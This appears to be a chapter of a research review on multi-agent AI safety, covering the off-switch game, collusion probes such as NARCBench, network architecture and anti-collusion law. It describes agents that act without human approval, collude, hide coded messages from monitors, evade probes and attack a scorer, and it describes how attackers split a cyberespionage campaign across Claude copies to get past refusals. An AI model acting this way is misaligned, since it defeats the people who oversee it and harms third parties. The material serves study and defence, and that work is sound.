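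Developers can make single-agent tests more realistic by adding roles, simulated colleagues and messages. This worked in the naming game, but researchers there only had to test histories with a few encounters and two words. Nobody can list every message an agent might receive from hundreds of others.

### Limits that each agent keeps and the group breaks

Suppose a network link can carry 100 units of data per second, and four agents each keep to a limit of 30. Three agents can send at most 90 units, which the link can carry, but four can send 120 and overload it without any of them breaking its limit. Testing any single agent, however thoroughly, would not reveal the problem. A limit of 25 would work for four agents, but not if a fifth joined.

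Some safety rules carry over to groups. If no agent deletes a file, the group never deletes one either. The rule about data fails because it limits how much each agent uses, while the danger depends on the group's total.

Huang and colleagues tested a similar problem in which agents also had a reason to take too much. Five agents shared a server with 20 units of computing power, and each could request between 2 and 8. If the requests totaled more than 20, the server gave each agent its request multiplied by (20/total)². The agents could use the full server by requesting 4 units each, but if all five requested 8, the total would be 40 and each would get only 8 × (20/40)² = 2.

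An agent that wants as much computing power as possible in the current round should still ask for 8 rather than 4. It gets 5.6 instead of 4 if the others request 4 each, and 2 instead of 1.2 if they request 8 each. The game is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma. Telling the agents to prioritize avoiding overload, or giving them both goals without ranking them, led to less overload than telling them to prioritize their own work, but none of the three prompts eliminated it.

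Tasks that look harmless can also add up to a harmful plan. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group, GTG-1002, had used Claude for cyber espionage. According to Anderson, the hackers had Claude divide the work into harmless-looking tasks, which other copies of Claude then carried out. A model that refuses every request it recognises as harmful can still contribute to such a campaign, because no single copy sees the whole plan.

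The table gives Hammond and colleagues' seven risk factors, with examples from other studies and incidents.

| Risk factor | How it can make a group unsafe | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Agents know different things and may hide them | The drone's false reports |
| Network effects | A change in one agent or link spreads to others | False proofs in DeepMind's shared library |
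| Selection pressures | Training or competition favours harmful behaviour | Copying successful defectors |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents react to one another in a feedback loop | Drivers who all change roads every day |
| Commitment problems | Agents can't make promises that others trust | Sellers who agree on a price and then undercut it |
| Emergent agency | The group has a goal or ability that no member has | Agents that pooled discoveries to attack Hugging Face |
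| Multi-agent security | Groups create new opportunities for attackers | The divided tasks in the GTG-1002 campaign |

### Agents that accept correction only when alone

Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) prove in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* that corrigibility can also fail to carry over from individual agents to a group. They start with a game in which a single agent can act, wait for a human's approval or switch itself off. Acting is worth u to both the agent and the human, and switching off is worth 0. The human knows u, but the agent has only a belief about it.

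If the agent waits, the human approves the action with probability

exp(u/β) / (exp(u/β) + 1).

The number β measures how often the human makes mistakes. With β = 1, the human approves an action worth 1 only 73% of the time.

An agent is corrigible if it expects waiting to be at least as good as acting or switching off. Suppose its belief about u is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The agent is then corrigible exactly when

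|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β).

An uncertain agent gains by waiting for the human, who knows more than it does, but once it is confident enough, it would rather not wait, because the human can make mistakes.

An agent is individually corrigible if it would wait when all the others are switched off. A group is corrigible if everyone waiting is a Nash equilibrium and if, in every pure-strategy equilibrium, waiting is at least as good for each agent as its other options.

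Individually corrigible agents always form a corrigible group if the values of their actions are additive. When two actions are worth u₁ + u₂ together, the human's choice about one doesn't depend on the other. Agent 2's choice therefore adds the same amount to all three of agent 1's payoffs, so waiting remains agent 1's best choice.

The proof breaks down if the actions affect each other's value. Let f(u₁, u₂) be the value of both actions together. If agent 2 acts, agent 1's action changes the total from u₂ to f(u₁, u₂), so its marginal contribution is

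z = f(u₁, u₂) − u₂.

Agent 1 now faces the single-agent game with z in place of u. It will wait only if its belief about z meets the condition for corrigibility, but individual corrigibility guarantees only that its belief about u₁ does. Suppose σ and β are both 1, so the limit on the mean is 0.5. An agent that expects its action to be worth 0.4 waits when alone. If the two actions together add an extra 0.15, its expected contribution rises to 0.55, and it acts without approval.

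Agrawal and colleagues give a fuller example in which two agents each control an advertising campaign and a manager can stop either one. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other to lose 0.48, with a standard deviation of 1 and β = 1. If both campaigns run, they share a budget and are worth 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. The table gives the payoff agent 1 expects, then the payoff agent 2 expects.

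| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 switches off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

Each agent would do better by waiting if the other were off (0.49 instead of 0.48). But if agent 2 waits, agent 1 does better by acting (0.41 instead of 0.39), and when agent 1 acts, agent 2 also does better by acting (0.10 instead of 0.03). The only pure-strategy equilibrium is for both to launch their campaigns without approval. An agent that waited would risk letting the manager run only the other campaign, which the waiting agent expects to lose money.

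These differences are small, and 0.48 is close to the individual limit of 0.5, but the failure also occurs in less extreme cases. If each agent expects its own campaign to earn m and the other campaign to lose m, then both agents acting is an equilibrium for every m above 0.3, by the condition on z.

The result depends on the human making mistakes. If the human always chose the best available outcome, waiting would never be worse than the alternatives, whatever the agents believed. The model also lets agents override the off switch, so a switch they could not override would prevent the failure. The model covers only two agents that choose at the same time and can't communicate.

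Trust between agents can matter as much as their beliefs about an action. An earlier version of the paper describes two countries whose AI systems detect a cyber threat. Each system gets a payoff of 6 if both wait for human approval and 3 if both act. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. It is an equilibrium for both to wait, and also for both to act, so the group is incorrigible by definition, even though it might behave well. A system should wait if it thinks the other has more than a one-in-three chance of waiting.

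In *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025) study a related problem in which a defending agent faces an adversary, and work out what the defender must believe about the game and the human's rationality to keep asking for supervision. Corrigibility in a group therefore depends on an agent's beliefs as well as its goals, and testing the agent alone may not reveal those beliefs.

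### Emergent agency

A group has emergent agency when it has a goal or capability that cannot be attributed to any of its members. An emergent capability is easier to demonstrate than an emergent goal, because researchers can give one agent the same tools and total computing budget as the group and see whether it can do the same things. METR thinks the Hugging Face attackers probably could not have reached some of their milestones alone. Those milestones are evidence of an emergent capability, although nobody ran this comparison.

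An emergent goal is harder to establish because many agents may pursue the same goal separately. Anderson cites work by Shen and colleagues, who found that organisations of AI agents often behaved less ethically than the underlying model did as a single agent. He gives no rates or details of the study's design. The difference could come from the group itself or from the roles and instructions an organisation gives its members. A fair comparison would give the single agent the same role, task and incentives.

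Even a fair comparison doesn't show whether the group changes its members' goals or pursues a goal that none of them has. Researchers could find out by testing two kinds of agent outside the group, with the same tools and opportunities.

| Explanation | Does a copy that never joined pursue the goal? | Does a member removed with its memory intact pursue it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agents share a flaw | Yes | Yes |
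| The group changed its members | No | Yes |
| The goal belongs only to the group | No | No |

The last row alone does not show that a group has a goal. Drivers who crowd onto one road cause a traffic jam that none of them wants, but the jam is not the group's goal. The evidence would be stronger if a group kept finding new ways to reach the same result when researchers blocked the old ones, even though no member was planning for that result.

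The Hugging Face attack doesn't meet this standard. Most of the agents whose transcripts METR examined wrote that they wanted to learn about the scorer, so individual agents had the goal, as well as the group.

### Why correlated failures matter

A flaw that many agents share can be dangerous even without emergent agency. Suppose each of 100 agents has a 1% chance of misbehaving on a given day, so that one misbehaves per day on average. If they misbehave independently, it is practically impossible for half of them to do so on the same day. If they always misbehave together, all 100 will do so about once every 100 days, which may overwhelm safeguards that can handle one bad agent.

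Anderson uses this point to argue that developers should worry more about context-dependent misalignment, in which a model pursues a harmful goal only in certain situations. Many older arguments about catastrophic risk assume instead that an AI system secretly pursues the same goal everywhere. If hundreds of copies of an agent that cheats only when stuck on a task get stuck in the same environment, they may all start to cheat at once, so such an agent can be more dangerous than it seems. A safety argument that relies on models having no consistent hidden goal would not cover this risk.

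Anderson describes two ways this could happen. Harmful ideas could spread from agent to agent, or something in a shared environment, such as a phrase in a company's code, could affect many agents directly. The evidence on spread is mixed. He cites Papadopoulos and colleagues, who found the risk easy to reduce at present, and Weckbecker and colleagues, who studied a subtler form of influence that would be much harder to filter.

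The same correlation can undermine oversight. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 1% of cases and its monitor fails in 1% of cases. If these failures are independent, misbehavior goes unnoticed about once in 10,000 cases. If they happen in exactly the same cases, it goes unnoticed once in 100. Anderson therefore recommends monitors from a different family of models.

Correlation also has an advantage. If all the agents share a flaw, testers need to find it in only one of them, and correcting the model corrects every copy. This helps only if the tests include the situation that triggers the flaw. Anderson also considers correlated failures less dangerous than a group of agents that plan to deceive their developers.

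### Do rogue groups become more ambitious?

Anderson makes a more speculative claim, that rogue groups will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them. He gives three reasons:

- **Formation:** an agent with an ambitious goal needs more resources, so it is more likely to seek help.
- **Drift:** if agents sometimes acquire new goals, those with ambitious ones have more reason to persuade others, so these goals may spread.
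- **Selection:** if developers or chance events destroy some groups, the most persistent and secretive ones will survive.

Anderson describes the evidence from the Hugging Face attack as mixed. The agents looked for others when they were stuck, as the first reason predicts. But many were stuck because their tasks were impossible as instructed, not because their goals were ambitious. The group also stayed focused on its cybersecurity tests rather than drifting towards a larger aim.

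The selection argument explains persistence better than it explains ambition. A group might keep restoring a message board, for example, only to share test answers. Ambitious goals may also be harder to spread, since agents that adopt them have to do more. Anderson acknowledges that it is unclear whether such goals spread more easily once one accounts for the greater effort behind them.

### Would better individual agents be enough?

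Better training of individual agents could prevent many of these failures. An agent that refuses to break into other people's servers, whatever its peers do, can't join an attack like the one on Hugging Face. The agents in the off-switch game are incorrigible together because they wait only when they expect to benefit. Agents that waited regardless of the payoff would remain corrigible in any group. Agrawal and colleagues cite a proposal that gives a single agent provable guarantees of corrigibility by ranking its objectives in strict order.

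This approach works best for rules that each agent can follow without knowing what the others do. It would not stop four agents from overloading a link unless they knew how many others were using it, and it would not help a model recognise a harmful plan when it sees only one harmless-looking part. In these cases the developer has to change the system, for example by setting a limit on total use.

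Another objection is that the results of many of the experiments depend heavily on the prompts. Huang and colleagues also ran a pricing game with three sellers, who colluded in one of five runs with a basic prompt, in none of five when the prompt added advice to value long-term returns, and in three of five when it also gave them a patient personality. With so few runs, these differences could be due to chance. Results also depend on the model. In a simulated warehouse, Gemini 2.5 Flash left its assigned role in nine of ten runs and GPT-4o mini in none. Both models are old by late 2026 standards.

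We therefore can't infer much about real systems from the exact rates. But the dependence on prompts is only partly reassuring, because real agents have prompts too, and agents in a group often write prompts for one another. A developer may not know in advance which wording an agent will receive.

Groups can also correct their members. When the biased clinician was not described as highly experienced, the auditor and summariser chose the correct treatment in all ten runs, so the group was safer than one of its members. In another experiment by Huang and colleagues, agents with conflicting cultural values planned a festival. When a summarising agent only reported their positions, one of three groups reached the researchers' threshold for agreement at some point. When it also suggested compromises, all three did. However, the summarising agent scored agreement itself, so its new instructions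 may have affected the scores as well as the negotiations.

A group gains more from checking its members' work when the checkers make different mistakes. If three reviewers each miss 30% of faults independently, only 2.7% of faults will get past all three. If they all miss the same faults, 30% will still get through. In the treatment experiment, the auditor and summariser stopped acting as separate checks once their prompts told them whom to trust.

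## Detecting and preventing harmful coordination

Agents that defer to another agent they trust are poor checks on one another, so an operator also needs a supervisor outside the group. The supervisor can look for harmful coordination in the agents' messages, actions, or internal activations (the numbers a model computes as it reads and writes).

Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, compared all three. Committees of three to eight Qwen3-14B agents discussed a case for four rounds, then voted between a fair option and one that the evidence did not support. In 1,000 sessions, some members were secretly instructed to push the unsupported option. All the instructed members voted for it in 412 of those sessions.

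The table shows how many of the 1,000 attempts each method caught before the vote, with a threshold that allowed false alarms in 1% of other sessions.

| Evidence | Method | Attempts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | Track which option each member argues for in public | 5% |
| Messages | Ask a language model to judge the public conversation | 25% |
| Actions | Flag votes for the worse option | 0% |
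| Activations | Classify each agent's internal state | 86% |

Messages reveal little if colluders keep quiet. In 57% of attempts, no colluder publicly argued for the worse option before the vote. Mohsin and Rahman treat the 5% result as an upper limit for anyone who reads the public record, but the language-model judge did better, so the limit applies only to detection based on members' stated positions. Colluders can also use a private channel or hide a code in ordinary text.

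Actions are clearer evidence, but they come late. Flagging votes separated successful collusion from honest sessions almost perfectly, but only after the committee had decided. COLOSSEUM also detects collusion late, because it compares a group's result with the best possible one. Honest agents may also make the same choice as colluders. In a second task, where honest reviewers sometimes approved flawed code, flagging votes caught only 15% of collusion attempts.

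Even with an 86% detection rate, the supervisor would raise many false alarms if collusion is rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 sessions involve collusion. The supervisor catches 86 of them but also flags about 999 of the 99,900 honest sessions, so only about 8% of its alarms are correct. With a stricter threshold that allowed false alarms in 0.1% of sessions, the same method caught 70% of attempts. In this example, about 41% of its alarms would then be correct.

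### NARCBench

The idea of searching several models' activations for collusion comes from *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026), which presents a set of tests called NARCBench. Each test has four agents, and in half the runs two of them first plan together on a private channel.

| Part | Task | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Core | A committee votes on one of 50 cases from 17 fields, such as medicine and finance | 100 |
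| Transfer | Six other kinds of task, such as reviewing code, promoting a stock or framing news | 72 |
| Stego | Blackjack with secret card counting | 40 |

In the blackjack games, one colluder counted the cards and hid the count in casual table talk, and the other decoded it and adjusted its bets. The colluders invented a new code for each of the 20 games. Claude Sonnet read the transcripts, along with some examples of collusion from the Core committees, and detected the collusion in 11 of the 20 games.

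Rose and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, on the Core committees. The probe learns the direction in activation space that best separates colluders from honest agents, and it scores each agent by how far its activations point that way. The researchers then combined the four agents' scores in several ways. One method takes the highest score, and another, Deception Split, subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest.

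If four agents have scores of 2.0, 1.8, 0.1 and −0.1, the highest score is 2.0. The top two average 1.9 and the bottom two average 0, so the split is 1.9. If the topic of a discussion raises all four scores to about 2, the highest score still looks suspicious, but the split falls to about 0. The split would also miss collusion among all four agents.

The next table gives the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen run with collusion scores higher than a randomly chosen run without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. Each range shows the worst and best results among five methods.

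| Model | Core (best method) | Transfer | Blackjack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | 0.48–0.88 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.00 | 0.73–0.93 | 0.99–1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 1.00 | 0.58–0.86 | 0.76–1.00 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.00 | 0.56–0.72 | 0.40–0.99 |

The probes therefore worked very well on familiar tasks and often well on new ones. But no method was best for every model and task, and an operator would have to choose one before knowing the results. On the blackjack games with gpt-oss-20b, comparing the agents' full activations scored 0.99, while Deception Split scored 0.40. The Transfer figures for this model cover only three of the six tasks, because the model refused or failed to collude in the others.

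A method with a high AUROC can also miss most collusion when few false alarms are allowed. With Llama 3.1 70B, the best method caught only 38% of collusion in the Transfer tasks at a 1% false-alarm rate. That figure is imprecise because there were only 36 honest runs, so a single false alarm is a rate of nearly 3%. Rose and colleagues also kept only the runs in which both colluders coordinated and carried out their plan, which probably made collusion easier to detect.

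The method requires access to every agent's activations. Companies that run their own open-weight models have this access, as do AI providers that monitor their own models, but a marketplace where different companies' agents trade does not. OpenAI could have read the activations of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but that attack involved about 700 agents, and the largest groups in the NARCBench experiments had eight.

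### Instructions or decisions?

In NARCBench, the researchers told every colluder, and no honest agent, to collude. A probe could therefore succeed by detecting the instruction, whether or not the agent followed it.

Mohsin and Rahman tested this by adding agents that received the same instruction plus a note that they had decided to refuse. A probe trained as in NARCBench could not distinguish colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46). Including refusers in the training data raised the AUROC to 1.00, but it dropped to 0.61 when the researchers removed the instruction and private messages from the text the model read. Unfamiliar input to the probe may account for some of this drop. In three repetitions with other models or another task, the AUROC fell only to between 0.75 and 0.80.

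Activations seem to contain some information about the decision itself. In another version of the experiment, all the agents received the same prompt and chose whether to collude. A probe trained on their choices scored 0.73 at distinguishing colluders from refusers after the researchers removed the instruction. But at a 1% false-alarm rate, the best version of the probe caught only 45% of collusion attempts.

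A probe that mainly detects instructions is still useful when the operator cannot see them, such as when an attacker has inserted one into an agent's input. It may also detect goals that come from training. Mohsin and Rahman fine-tuned some agents on colluders' replies, which made them push the worse option without being instructed to. The probe trained with refusers separated these agents almost perfectly from agents fine-tuned on honest replies. However, at its original threshold it also flagged 21% of the honest groups, so an operator would have to set a new threshold for each system.

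Colluders may also try to avoid detection. When agents were told about the monitor and colluders were told to evade it, the share of collusion attempts caught fell from 87% to 55%. Agents trained to evade a probe might evade detection more often.

The hardest test is detecting collusion that nobody requested. Both teams used the experiment in which agents approved each other's work without the required log. When Rose and colleagues repeated it, three of their five methods did no better than chance, and the best scored 0.73. Mohsin and Rahman's probe also performed at chance, while a simple classifier based on the agents' words scored 0.89.

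The two papers seem to disagree about how openly these agents colluded. Mohsin and Rahman say that the agents discussed collusion in their messages. Rose and colleagues looked instead at agents' explanations and private notes, and found it stated in only 2 of 229 rounds. Their count included rounds in which just one agent broke the rule, so many of those agents may have relaxed the rule separately, with no agreement to state.

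### How architecture changes the risk

Operators can also try to prevent harm through a system's architecture, meaning the agents' roles, the communication network and what each agent can see. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tested how these choices affect a group's response to harmful user requests. In a star network, a central agent divides up the task and instructs the others. In a chain, each agent passes its output to the next. In a mesh, all the agents can talk to one another.

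The table shows the share of harmful and ordinary tasks that GPT-4o agents completed.

| Architecture | Browser, harmful | Browser, ordinary | Coding, harmful | Coding, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10% | 93% | 9% | 58% |
| Star, one agent carries out the plan | 5% | 83% | 14% | 60% |
| Star, two specialists | 38% | 95% | 26% | 42% |
| Star, four specialists | 31% | 98% | 18% | 48% |
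| Chain, four specialists | 16% | 95% | 43% | 56% |
| Mesh, four specialists | 7% | 81% | 21% | 54% |
| Mesh, four specialists, shared memory | 8% | 98% | 15% | 62% |

In the browser tasks, splitting the work between two specialists made the system slightly better at ordinary tasks and almost four times as likely to complete harmful ones. Like the copies of Claude in the GTG-1002 campaign, specialists in a star network see only small parts of the task, such as which button to click. In a mesh network, every agent sees the full request and can object.

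The chain was the riskiest architecture for coding. Hagag and colleagues suggest that its sequence of design, coding, review and testing made a harmful request look like an ordinary specification by the time it reached the later agents.

Shared memory had mixed effects. In a mesh, it raised the number of ordinary browser tasks completed from 34 to 41 of 42, but the agents also completed one more harmful task out of 100. In a star of coding agents, it raised the share of harmful tasks completed from 18% to 24% and lowered the share of ordinary tasks completed from 48% to 38%.

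The model often mattered more than the architecture. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks, however roles were divided, and none of the harmful coding tasks. Qwen3-VL completed 9% of the harmful browser tasks when working alone and 40% with two specialists. A third set of tasks, in which agents operated a desktop computer, provides little evidence about the trade-off because the agents completed almost no ordinary tasks.

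These experiments measure misuse by a person. An architecture that resists such misuse may make collusion between agents easier. A mesh lets every agent see the whole task but gives any two agents a direct channel. Messages are easier to monitor in a star, but the specialists can't see the purpose of the work. An operator could show every specialist the original request while still routing messages through the centre, but Hagag and colleagues did not report testing this combination.

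### Borrowing tools from human markets

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) sorts the measures used against human cartels into five groups and proposes versions for AI agents. Most of these measures rely on colluders having a lasting identity, a memory and something to lose.

| Tool | What it assumes | Whether agents fit |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Offenders keep their identity and dislike losing money or access | Poorly, if a slightly altered copy can return with a clean record |
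| Leniency for informers | Colluders know what they are doing, remember the evidence and fear that a partner will confess first | Uncertain, because an agent can learn to collude without recognising it |
| Monitoring | Supervisors can link actions to an agent and know what honest behaviour looks like | Partly, because logs are plentiful but similar agents may act alike without coordinating |
| Market design | Colluders need to observe and recognise one another | Often, though copies of one model may make matching choices without contact |
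| Governance | Someone lasting is responsible and can intervene | Yes for the companies involved, but not for the agents themselves |

A fine deters collusion only if its expected cost exceeds the gain. In the experiment by Yao and colleagues, the two sellers that cut their output each gained 3.125 per round. Suppose a platform detects collusion in 20% of rounds and wrongly fines honest sellers in 1%. A fine of F then costs a colluding seller 0.2F per round on average and an honest one 0.01F. Competing is more profitable only if F exceeds about 16.4 (3.125/0.19), which is over half of a colluding seller's profit per round.

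A fine affects a Q-learner only if it enters the learner's reward. Idowu and colleagues describe an experiment by Chica and colleagues in which Q-learning platforms paid a penalty for charging more than the market average. Collusion fell towards zero as the penalty rose. Enforcing this rule requires no proof of an agreement, but it could also punish a seller that charges more because its costs are higher. A language-model agent with fixed weights can respond to a fine only if its prompt gives it a reason to avoid the loss, and it starts its next game with no memory of the penalty.

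Leniency works by making cartel members fear that another will confess first. In 2016 the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion, while MAN, which had revealed the cartel, avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion. Idowu and colleagues describe a similar scheme for pricing agents that Banerjee proposed in 2023. A platform promises the first seller to cut its price that it will make up the seller's lost revenue if the others cut their prices in retaliation. If the scheme works, sellers compete immediately and the platform never pays.

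If a promised payment for reporting collusion is never made, it is hard for a Q-learner to learn about, because the Q-learner would have to trigger the payment while exploring. A language model could read the rule in its prompt. But agents might collude and then take turns reporting each other to collect the payments.

Market design can discourage collusion while relying less on fear of penalties. Sealed bids, for example, stop cartel members from immediately seeing and punishing a partner that undercuts them. The European Commission took a similar approach when it had container shipping companies stop announcing their pricing intentions. For AI agents, Idowu and colleagues suggest delaying information about rivals, mixing different models and regularly changing agents' names and partners.

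Changing agents' names conflicts with sanctions, however, because a platform cannot penalise a repeat offender it no longer recognises. The platform would have to hide agents' identities from one another while keeping its own record of who controls each one. It could then fine the company behind an agent, which has a lasting identity, records and money to lose. Idowu and colleagues warn that such fines could unfairly punish companies for behaviour they did not program. But the fines would also give companies a reason to test their agents together before using them.

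Governance measures include independent audits, low-stakes trials and a shutdown switch that people control. These measures do not depend on agents being deterred by losses, but human reviewers cannot check millions of interactions a day.

### Written prohibitions and outside enforcement

An operator's simplest option is to tell agents not to collude. *Institutional AI* (2026) compares this with outside enforcement in a Cournot market, where sellers choose quantities and the total determines the price. It tests three conditions:

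- Agents try to maximise profit, with no rules against collusion.
- Agents have the same goal, but their prompt also contains written rules against collusion.
- A separate system monitors the agents, fines violations and gives credits. Each round it tells every agent whether it is clear, under review, penalised or rehabilitated, and how it can recover.

The enforcement system changes the agents' incentives rather than directly changing their decisions, and it keeps a record that others can audit. The researchers look for signs that sellers are dividing up the market, such as unusually high specialisation and concentration.

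Rose and colleagues conclude from the experiment that written prohibitions alone do not prevent collusion when agents are also pushing for the highest profit. This supports adding enforcement, but the third condition combines fines with a reminder in every round. Sending the same reminders without fines would show how much of any improvement comes from the fines.

Other experiments suggest that the effect of a prohibition depends on the model. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) tested two sellers that used a distilled DeepSeek model, a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one. When the prompt told them to avoid collusion, their profits fell but their prices rose sharply, which left buyers worse off. A regulator who looked only at profits would have missed this harm and thought the instruction worked. Prompts steered GPT-5.4 away from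 collusion more effectively. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, a similar instruction against collusion pushed prices below the competitive level.

Later changes to a prompt could also undo a prohibition. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), automatically improving agents' prompts led the agents to stable tacit collusion that carried over to new markets. A company that lets software search for more profitable prompts could therefore get collusion without asking for it. But the resulting strategies were written in language people could read, so an auditor could inspect them.

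### Official guidance and the law

The Australian government commissioned Gradient Institute's *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), which it published in August. The report sorts controls by who is able to apply them:

- **One organisation runs all the agents.** It can restrict messages to fixed formats, use a mixture of models, appoint an agent to keep the others on task and save checkpoints so that it can undo errors.
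- **Several organisations share an environment.** They can agree on common rules, share monitoring data and stop activity automatically when, for example, prices change in step. They can also test whether agents behave differently when told that nobody is monitoring them.
- **Nobody is in charge.** An organisation can tightly restrict its agents or let them deal only with agents that follow the same voluntary standards.

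In the open setting, one party may pose as many agents to fake a consensus or a good reputation. Gradient Institute recommends identity systems that show when several agents belong to the same person or company. It acknowledges that the infrastructure for this is not yet widespread.

Fixed message formats make secret agreements harder but not impossible. OpenAI's agents communicated through folder names, and sellers limited to five characters sent one another arrows. Shared monitoring therefore needs to cover actions as well as messages. It would rarely include activations, because companies would have to give one another access to their models' internal states.

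Besides the general ban on price-fixing agreements, some newer laws deal specifically with pricing software. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, prohibits using or distributing a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or coercing others to adopt the prices it recommends. The law covers algorithms that two or more parties use and that draw on competitors' data.

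Two sellers that take advice from the same model, as in Cao and Hu's theory, might be using such an algorithm, but a court would still have to find a conspiracy or coercion. If each seller has its own agent and the agents learn to match prices without an agreement, the law probably does not apply.
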